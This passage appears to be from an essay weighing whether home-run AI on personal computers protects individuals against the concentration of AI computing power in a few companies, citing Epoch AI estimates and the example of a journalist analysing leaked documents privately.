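If large defenders keep people safe, a household running AI on a gaming PC would still depend on them to find flaws in its software and stop attacks on the services it uses. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that five companies owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Companies like these could charge for protection, or give the best of it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

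This dependence could grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration, it supposes that they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such fast growth can last without dramatic economic change, but even a much smaller increase in the two companies' share would leave individuals further behind.

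Relying on larger computers for defence weakens the argument that wide ownership prevents concentrated power. Millions of people could have obedient AI systems while only a few organisations had enough computing power to protect or dominate them. These large defenders might also ask for more access to people's computers, arguing that they need it to detect and stop attacks.

Supporters of home AI can reply that a private system still protects its owner from abuse by those organisations. For example, a journalist could examine leaked government documents on her own PC without leaving a record of her questions on a company's servers, and the government could not cut off her access by pressuring the company. She doesn't need as much computing power as the government, because one machine is enough for her task, as it may be for an attacker's.

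A home PC won't protect its owner if the police seize it, or if the government uses its own AI to track her through the streets. She also relies on developers to keep publishing good models, and most of those come from companies that could stop. Volunteers can also pool their computers to train models. Epoch AI expects such projects to remain behind the frontier, but not very far behind, so they might be able to keep producing useful models if the large companies stopped publishing theirs.
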